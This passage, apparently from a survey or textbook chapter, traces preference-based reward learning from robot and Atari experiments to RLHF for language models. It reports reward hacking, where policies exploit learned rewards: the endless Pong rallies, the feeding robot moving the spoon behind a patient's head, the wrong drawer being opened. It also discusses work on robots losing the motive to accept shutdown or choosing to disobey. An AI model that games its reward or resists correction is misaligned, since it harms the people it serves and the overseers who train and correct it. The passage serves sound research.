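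The most striking failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going forever. As Leike and colleagues explain, a policy that keeps exploring after the feedback stops reaches situations nobody has judged. If the reward model overestimates the reward there, the policy learns to seek those situations out. When comparisons continue throughout training, a person sees the strange behaviour and can judge it worse than the alternative.

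### What came from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour and colleagues' papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They choose questions by the reward model's uncertainty, which is similar to the method Daniel and colleagues used for the grasping hand. They describe their main contribution as one of scale.

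| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Whole runs | Short runs from the same chosen state | Clips of one to two seconds from the learner's own runs |
| What the program fits | A weighted sum of features | A target policy | A neural network that reads raw observations |
| Who answers | Mostly a program | A program | Contractors, the researchers and a program |
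| Typical number of answers | 2 to 30 | 15 to 500 | 700 to 5,500 |

Using short clips instead of whole runs made it practical to collect many more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many as Akrour and colleagues, but needed less than ten times as much human time. They needed the extra comparisons because a neural network has to learn from them which parts of an image matter.

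### Fewer questions for robot arms

Later researchers applied the method to simulated robot arms, where it needed a very large number of comparisons. PEBBLE, a well-known version from 2021, makes better use of the robot's past experience but still took 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, a person would need almost 28 hours, so a program gave the answers instead. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the number by starting with a reward model already trained on related tasks, since tasks such as opening a window and opening a door have a lot in common.

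They pre-trained the reward model on artificial comparisons from ten tasks, using a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Ordinary pre-training looks for weights that work well on the known tasks. This technique looks for weights that work well after a small amount of further training:

ψ ← ψ − β∇ Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

Here ψ stands for the network's weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, L for the cross-entropy loss, and α and β for step sizes. The inner bracket is a trial learning step on one task. The outer step changes the starting weights to reduce the loss after the trial step. When a new task begins, the program fits the model to the first few answers. After each later batch, it goes back to the pre-trained weights and fits them to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

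On six new tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, the method needed a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE. On all but one, its final policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward. Real people then gave the answers for two of these tasks. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a summary of the work, reports 100 per cent success on the window task after 64 human answers and 95 per cent at closing a door after 100. With the same numbers of answers, PEBBLE reached 10 and 75 per cent.

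PEBBLE did fairly well at closing the door because slamming the arm into it is enough. Pre-training had taught the other reward model to favour grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of prior knowledge being a hindrance. They also found that people often could not answer questions chosen by disagreement, because the two clips looked identical. They added a "skip" button and asked more questions chosen at random.

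They also tested the method on a real Franka arm, but trained those policies in simulation on artificial answers, so none of the experiments combined human answers with a physical robot. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. In two pushing tests, the block ended up 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres from its target, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 for PEBBLE.

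### One reward model for many tasks

Hejna and Sadigh still had to adapt the reward model to each new task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and estimates how far through the task the robot has got. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model already trained on images and text.

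Earlier models of this kind learned from successful demonstrations, with the time elapsed as the label: halfway through the video, the task counts as half done. Such labels make no sense for a robot that picks up a marker and drops it. But it is easy to say that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one, and this is where comparisons come in. Liang and colleagues built their comparisons automatically, without asking people for new judgements, in three ways:

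- They paired two attempts at the same task that differed in how far they got, such as a success and a failure.
- They paired videos of two different tasks and gave the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other one gets zero progress.
- They took a successful video and played part of it backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The original wins.

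Robometer's dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. About 140,000 come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Training combines three losses, for progress, whether the task is finished, and which of two videos is better. The model receives eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so that it can't use length as a sign of quality.

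The 2017 method applies the comparison loss directly to the reward, whereas Robometer makes comparisons with a separate output and the robot learns from the progress output. Comparisons therefore affect Robometer's reward only through the parts of the network that the outputs share. They still made a large difference in tests on several hundred videos from new scenes at three universities.

| Training | Agreement between progress and time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts |
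|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures run from −1 to 1. The first is nearly useless for telling these models apart, since a model that only reported elapsed time would get a perfect score. A score of 0.64 on the second means that about 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. RoboReward, the strongest competing model, scored 0.50.

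Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve policies on real robots. On a simple task, at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning raised a robot arm's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer, and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but stayed at 20 with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. People only had to put the objects back between attempts. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

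Robometer relies on camera images, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object slips. Other groups soon adopted it. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), for example, treats it as the upper bound for other rewards in simulated experiments.

Independent tests suggest more caution about rewards for individual moments. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but within an attempt the scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models can track forward progress well and still respond poorly when progress reverses. A policy trained on such scores could earn reward for activity that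 doesn't advance the task.

Robometer needs no new human comparisons, but it learns little about how people want a task done. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) went back to asking people for comparisons, this time of real robots that folded shorts, put toast on a plate, laid a table and placed a cube in a bowl. They built directly on the 2017 method but dropped its short clips. In a long task, one clip may show the robot fetching a plate and the other placing a fork, and it isn't clear what a preference between them would mean.

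The judges watched two whole attempts and compared them on qualities they could name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. If asked only which attempt is better, a judge has to choose between a fast one and a safe one without saying why. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an input and scores each quality separately. The policy learns to reproduce recorded actions given the scores of the run they came from, and the user then asks it for high scores. Across the four real tasks and two simulated ones, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a single overall preference or only a success signal. The user can also ask for different qualities later without retraining the robot.

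## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on a learned reward

A policy can reach situations that nobody has judged and settle on those that the reward model rates too highly, as the endless Pong rallies showed. This can happen even if the model fits every judgement people have made so far.

Suppose people compare videos of a robot wiping a table with a force p between 0 and 4 newtons. The true value of wiping with force p is 8p − p², so pressing harder raises the value up to 4 newtons and lowers it beyond that. A learned reward of 4p ranks every pair of videos correctly, but it keeps rising above 4 newtons. At 10 newtons the learned reward is 40, while the true value has fallen from 16 at 4 newtons to −20.

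Errors in a reward model can lead a robot to choose a worse behaviour even when they average out to zero. Suppose the robot has one familiar behaviour worth 2, which the reward model scores correctly. Its unfamiliar behaviours are all worth 0, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot tries ten of them, there is a 21 per cent chance that at least one scores above 2 and replaces the good behaviour. If it tries a hundred, the chance is 90 per cent. Trying more behaviours makes this mistake more likely, which is why researchers call the problem over-optimisation.

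### A frozen reward in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined the problem more closely while trying to make the 2017 method more efficient. An expert first played several episodes of each of nine games, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then trained on a learned reward while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, up to 6,800 pairs per game. In some runs, the program automatically added comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the early policy's.

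Demonstrations and comparisons worked better together than separately. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. This was partly because a policy can exploit rewards that come at slightly the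 wrong moment, and the learned rewards generally matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25.

In most runs a program that knew the game's score gave the answers, so human error was probably not the cause. When contractors gave the answers, they got 5 to 10 per cent wrong and sometimes taught a different goal from the game's. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, so the policy sometimes did better by missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the policy became passive.

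### Good predictions and bad policies

Researchers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can pass this check and still be useless for training a policy. They used three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons that a program had answered using the true reward.

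| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the reward it was given. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has a signed distance of +10, and one 10 centimetres behind it has a signed distance of −10. The two measures are equal in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past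 the mouth, so moving it behind the patient's head earns more reward than feeding the patient.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning let the policy move far faster than anything in that data. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model rewards something that accompanies good behaviour but does not make it good. Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds helped a great deal in reaching. It did not help in feeding, where the distance to the mouth does matter but the model had used it wrongly.

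Hiding relevant information from the reward model also hurt performance. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so a reward model may need information that the policy does not.

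Higher accuracy did not guarantee better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added realistic errors to the answers, some models that predicted 99.5 per cent of comparisons correctly produced worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 per cent correctly. However, the main results come from the least favourable arrangement, in which all the comparisons were collected before training. If people had also compared behaviour during training, someone watching the feeding robot would presumably have marked it down the first time the spoon went behind the patient's head.

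### Asking for reasons

A comparison shows which behaviour a person prefers but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, a model that rewards redness fits the answers perfectly, but it may later choose a small red box over a large blue one. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, therefore adds a short reason to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box".

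A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training requires the first part to account for the choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward for the remainder to be the same for both trajectories. In a simplified example, the first coordinate is size and the second is redness, with the large red box at (3, 2) and the small blue one at (1, −2). A reason about size gives ψ = (1, 0). The difference in size, 3 versus 1, then has to explain the preference, and the difference in redness should not affect the reward.

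In simulated tasks, including one where the colours were swapped after training, ReCouPLe's rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods, and policies for new tasks performed up to twice as well. Reasons seem most useful when the model has picked the wrong feature. They probably wouldn't have prevented the feeding robot's failure, since "because the spoon is closer to the mouth" doesn't explain what the robot should do behind the head.

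### Ready-made reward models for robots

General-purpose reward models such as Robometer face a harder version of the problem, because people use them on new tasks, usually without updating them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built such a model to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Their main data source was mostly successful demonstrations, so they created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting a successful video short so that it showed only partial progress.

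They tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, using scores that people had checked. No model did well on every kind of task, though their own two models ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. On a real robot, reinforcement learning worked better with rewards from the larger of their two models than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it worked best with rewards given by people.

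Lee and colleagues also report that more accurate reward models led to better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They compared models at several stages of training, including one with no training on the task, whereas Tien and colleagues' models all had high accuracy. These different ranges of accuracy would explain why the two findings seem to contradict each other. Accuracy is probably useful for ruling out poor reward models, but much less useful for deciding whether one that seems excellent is safe to optimise.

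Scores on the scale from 1 to 5 can also be unreliable. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a model both score robot videos and compare them in pairs, and the scores contradicted the comparisons in about 20 per cent of cases. The comparisons agreed better with human judgement, so the researchers corrected the scores to match them.

These models tend to miss bad execution. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three recent reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models put 72 to 77 per cent of pairs in the right order for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools, where guessing would get 50. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and the predicted rewards kept rising. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures, which laboratories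 avoid producing and often discard. Showing one of the models real videos of failures before it scored an attempt brought its scores closer to people's judgements.

### Scores that follow the clock

RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in the November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues, was designed to separate real progress on a task from the usual signs of it. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, so the correct score can fall as well as rise. Some videos show a robot wiping with an empty gripper, putting an object in the wrong place, or knocking over what it has just arranged. In others, the decisive moment is hidden from the camera.

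The best of the 27 evaluators ranked whole attempts well, but within an attempt their scores mostly followed elapsed time. The top tenth of attempts as ranked by Robometer, RoboReward or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. The table shows how well several models detected when the robot lost progress.

| Evaluator | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
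|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, smaller version | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut, trained on failures and recoveries | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24% | 74% |

About nine in ten changes in the correct score were upwards. A program that always answered "rising" therefore outperformed half of the specialised single-camera models on a measure that weights rises and falls equally.

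A wrong placement was harder to detect than a dropped object, because it looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues conclude that how good a reward model must be depends on its use. Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only a correct ranking, but training a policy on step-by-step scores will steer it toward motions that score well without completing the task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully.

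### Opening the wrong drawer

This happened in an experiment the survey cites. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a frozen copy of Robometer supplying the reward. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of whether the drawer was open. They separately counted the failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

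| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. Robometer scored a success above a failure involving the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

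Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy that stays near its starting point. If π₀ is the initial policy and r the reward, the new policy produces a trajectory τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β),

where a smaller β allows a greater departure from π₀. Under gentle training, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, so both of the first two had to grow.

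A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. At the start, 17 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14 per cent opened the wrong drawer. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, the formula would raise these shares to about 30 and 23 per cent. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if the reward model scores it below opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than fumbling.

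The problem carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials with each type of policy, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 per cent before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measure. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy lay nearby. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores for the untrained policy to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

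### Fresh labels and familiar behaviour

The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting judgements during training. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. Even with fresh comparisons, the game score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially when many of the comparisons were wrong. People can also judge a behaviour only after it has happened, which is harmless in an Atari game but may not be when a robot moves a spoon near someone's face. Collecting judgements also requires people to watch the training, and avoiding that is the main attraction of a ready-made reward model.

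Luo and colleagues propose a check that can be done before training. A person labels one batch of the initial policy's attempts (between 120 and 512 in their studies, compared with 5,040 attempts in a full training run). If the reward model scores a recognisable kind of failure higher than the attempts that failure could replace, training will probably make the failure more common. This rule was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made the prediction beforehand in seven. It can only test for failures that somebody has thought of and that the initial policy already produces.

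They also repaired the reward by moving every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its original place after each simulated attempt. They then rendered the pictures again and scored the new ones with Robometer, so opening the upper drawer earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's measure. The repair requires a simulator during training, though the resulting policies also worked better on the real arm.

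A second remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from its initial behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over what the new policy π does. It grows as the new policy does things that the initial policy π₀ rarely did. Developers of language models use the same penalty. In the drawer task it would have helped little, because the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent of attempts. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily with the KL divergence, so gentler training only delayed them.

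Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on the distance from the reward model's training data, which seems closer to the real problem. Performance got even worse. They had to estimate the distance with another learned network, and the policy exploited that network's errors too. They still think another form of penalty could work. However, any such penalty limits how much the policy can improve, because it keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour.

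### Doubting the reward: the lava example

Another approach is to keep many possible reward functions and act cautiously where they disagree. An ensemble of networks, like the three that Christiano and colleagues averaged, is a simple version. But networks trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. If the spoon always approaches from the front in the data, all the networks may assign high reward to spoon positions behind the head.

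Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed the idea in the case of rewards that engineers write by hand. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests a reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava, which the designer never considered. If the reward has no penalty for lava, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through the lava.

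Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well on the test maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour on the test maps).

This is the exponential choice model again, with reward functions as the options and β now measuring the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. No test map contained lava, so the designer would have seen the same behaviour whatever value the written reward gave lava. That value is therefore no evidence of lava's true value, and the robot should remain as uncertain about the true value as before.

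Suppose a dirt square is worth −1 point and a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long route crosses eight of dirt. In the worst case the short route is worth −24 and the long one −8, so a robot that guards against the worst case takes the long route. A robot that averaged the possible rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir recommended, would value lava at 0 and take the short one. Being uncertain about the reward therefore protects the robot only if it is also cautious. In simulated grids, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward.

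Such a robot avoids everything new, including things its designer would welcome, such as a freshly paved road. It could ask about the new surface instead, but that brings back the problem of choosing good questions. A more serious problem is that the robot must be able to tell that something is new. If its features describe lava as reddish dirt, it won't recognise the lava as new. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out what behaviour would have resulted from other rewards the designer might have written.

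### A game with one shared reward

Inverse reward design assumes the designer does nothing more after writing the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a person and a robot as two players in a game. Both are scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. This gives the robot a reason to learn the reward function and the person a reason to teach it.

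Teaching well can mean not acting like an expert. In the paper's example, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If only the person's turn counted, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 more, bringing the total value to 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this gain because it assumes that the demonstrator ignores the robot.

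The same reasoning gives a robot a reason to accept correction, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed. Suppose a robot believes its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person knows the plan's value, they will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −8, for an average of 5. But a robot that is certain of its reward gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision.

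Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can lose its motive to obey a shutdown command if there is a mistake in its set of possible rewards. If that set leaves out something the person cares about, as the feeding robot's reward model left out the food, the robot may grow confident in a wrong reward and treat the command as a mistake by the person. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers can verify separately, so that it still works when the model of human preferences is wrong.

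In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot with a good model of people's preferences can do better by occasionally disobeying, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims. Because a poor model undermines this advantage, they looked for ways a robot could detect that its model was wrong, and suggested that it should err on the side of obedience.

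## What passed from robot trajectories to language models

By 2018 researchers had trained policies on learned rewards in games, in simulations and on a few physical robots, and they knew that a policy can exploit such a reward. That year *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed using learned rewards far more widely, for tasks such as answering emails and writing software. The proposal assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, it is easier to judge a result than to produce one.

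Leike and colleagues listed five obstacles, most of them already familiar from robots: too little feedback, feedback that doesn't cover the situations the policy reaches, loopholes in the reward, mistakes too serious to make even once, and training that stalls even though the reward is correct. They called the loopholes possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. To help people judge work as long as a novel, they suggested training assistant models in the same way to summarise the plot and check the characters.

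### Four continuations and a choice

OpenAI soon tried the method on text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and GPT-2 had learned to do this by predicting the next token in a large collection of web pages. The researchers wanted it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

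For each passage, a person picked the best of four continuations. The reward model was fitted to these choices using the exponential choice model, with four options instead of two. About 5,000 choices were enough to fine-tune a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the introductory ones. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news stories, but they liked the first three sentences of the article even better. Ziegler and colleagues hadn't meant to teach copying. They suspected that labellers were checking for it as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate. Copying did keep the summaries accurate,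 with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries correct, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

Two smaller episodes resemble the robot experiments. The researchers had first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the improving text, much as people had judged the virtual dog against its past behaviour. Later, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward favoured it, and by morning the model was writing fluent English that was always sexually explicit.

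### Summaries, then instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on the quality of the labels. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a chat room, and kept checking that labellers agreed with the researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of two-way choices, compared with 73 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves.

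"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used 64,832 human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.

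The labels took thousands of hours, about two minutes or more per comparison, while a pair of robot clips took a few seconds. Partly because reading is slow, Ziegler and colleagues had shown four continuations at once, so that people had to read each passage only once.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to nearly anything that customers asked for. Their models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, and about 40 contractors supplied the feedback. Training had three stages:

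1. Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn a higher predicted reward on 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody supplied any labels.

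Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the second stage produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when it was trained on all the pairs shuffled together. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step prevented the overfitting.

In 85 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3. They also preferred the smallest model's responses, though it had only 1.3 billion parameters and the original GPT-3 had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by also training them on ordinary text during this stage. They noted that the models had mostly learned the preferences of the contractors and of the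 researchers who instructed them.

### The same parts under new names

Nearly every part of the 2017 method has a counterpart in InstructGPT.

| Part | Simulated robots, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the robot observes | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token |
| Trajectory | One run | One response |
| Comparison | Two clips of one to two seconds, usually from different situations | Two or more whole responses to the same prompt |
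| Learned reward | A small network that scores every step | A reward model, itself built from a language model, that scores the whole response |
| Policy | A network that starts with random weights | A pretrained language model |

The loss function for pairwise comparisons is also the same. Most of what changed follows from the differences between text and robots.

A robot policy that starts from random weights has to learn how to move as well as what people want. GPT-2 could already write, so a few thousand human comparisons were enough to steer it towards one of the styles it could already produce. The reward model also starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, so it doesn't have to learn to read from the comparisons, whereas the 2017 reward network wasn't pretrained.

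The reward also arrives only once, at the end of the response, and the discount factor is 1. This makes each response a single decision, known in reinforcement learning as a "bandit" problem. As a result, the model in which people judge by summed reward and the one in which they judge by regret make identical predictions about whole responses to the same prompt. But one number for several hundred tokens doesn't show which sentence was good.

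Adding a given token to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence, with no unknown physics involved. A program can therefore generate millions of responses without a simulator or a person to return a robot to its starting position. Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses in one training run. In a long conversation, the next state is less predictable because it also depends on what the user types.

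### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Language-model developers added a term to the reward that the 2017 method did not have. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the policy π trains on

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose training has made a response 20 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the response must score 0.3 higher to be worth the change.

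Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music. They used it to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote ungrammatical strings of cheerful words.

The penalty became more important because developers stopped collecting comparisons continuously during training, which had been a safeguard. In the 2017 experiments, ending the comparisons early had led to the endless Pong rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous labelling also produced better summaries, but it was hard to manage. Labelling, reward training and reinforcement learning ran as one large program, so a bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time someone noticed a careless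 labeller, the reward model had already learned from their answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in large batches instead, with each round collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it and then training the policy. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. A policy therefore trains for long periods on a frozen reward model, as it did when training failed in the Atari games.

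Language model researchers mostly dropped active query selection as well. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned it as something to try later, and the standard procedure in the next two papers was to sample responses and have people rank them. Robotics researchers had spent years on how to choose questions because each one took robot time. With text, the time goes into reading, and showing more responses per prompt reduces the reading needed for each comparison without calculating what an answer might reveal.

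### Over-optimisation, measured

A frozen reward model can fail badly with text too. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the policies' summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. They noted that others had seen similar behaviour in robotics.

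Measuring the effect in detail would take far more human labels than anyone could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models. At every stage, they could check the results against the gold model's scores.

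They compared two ways of using a reward model. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

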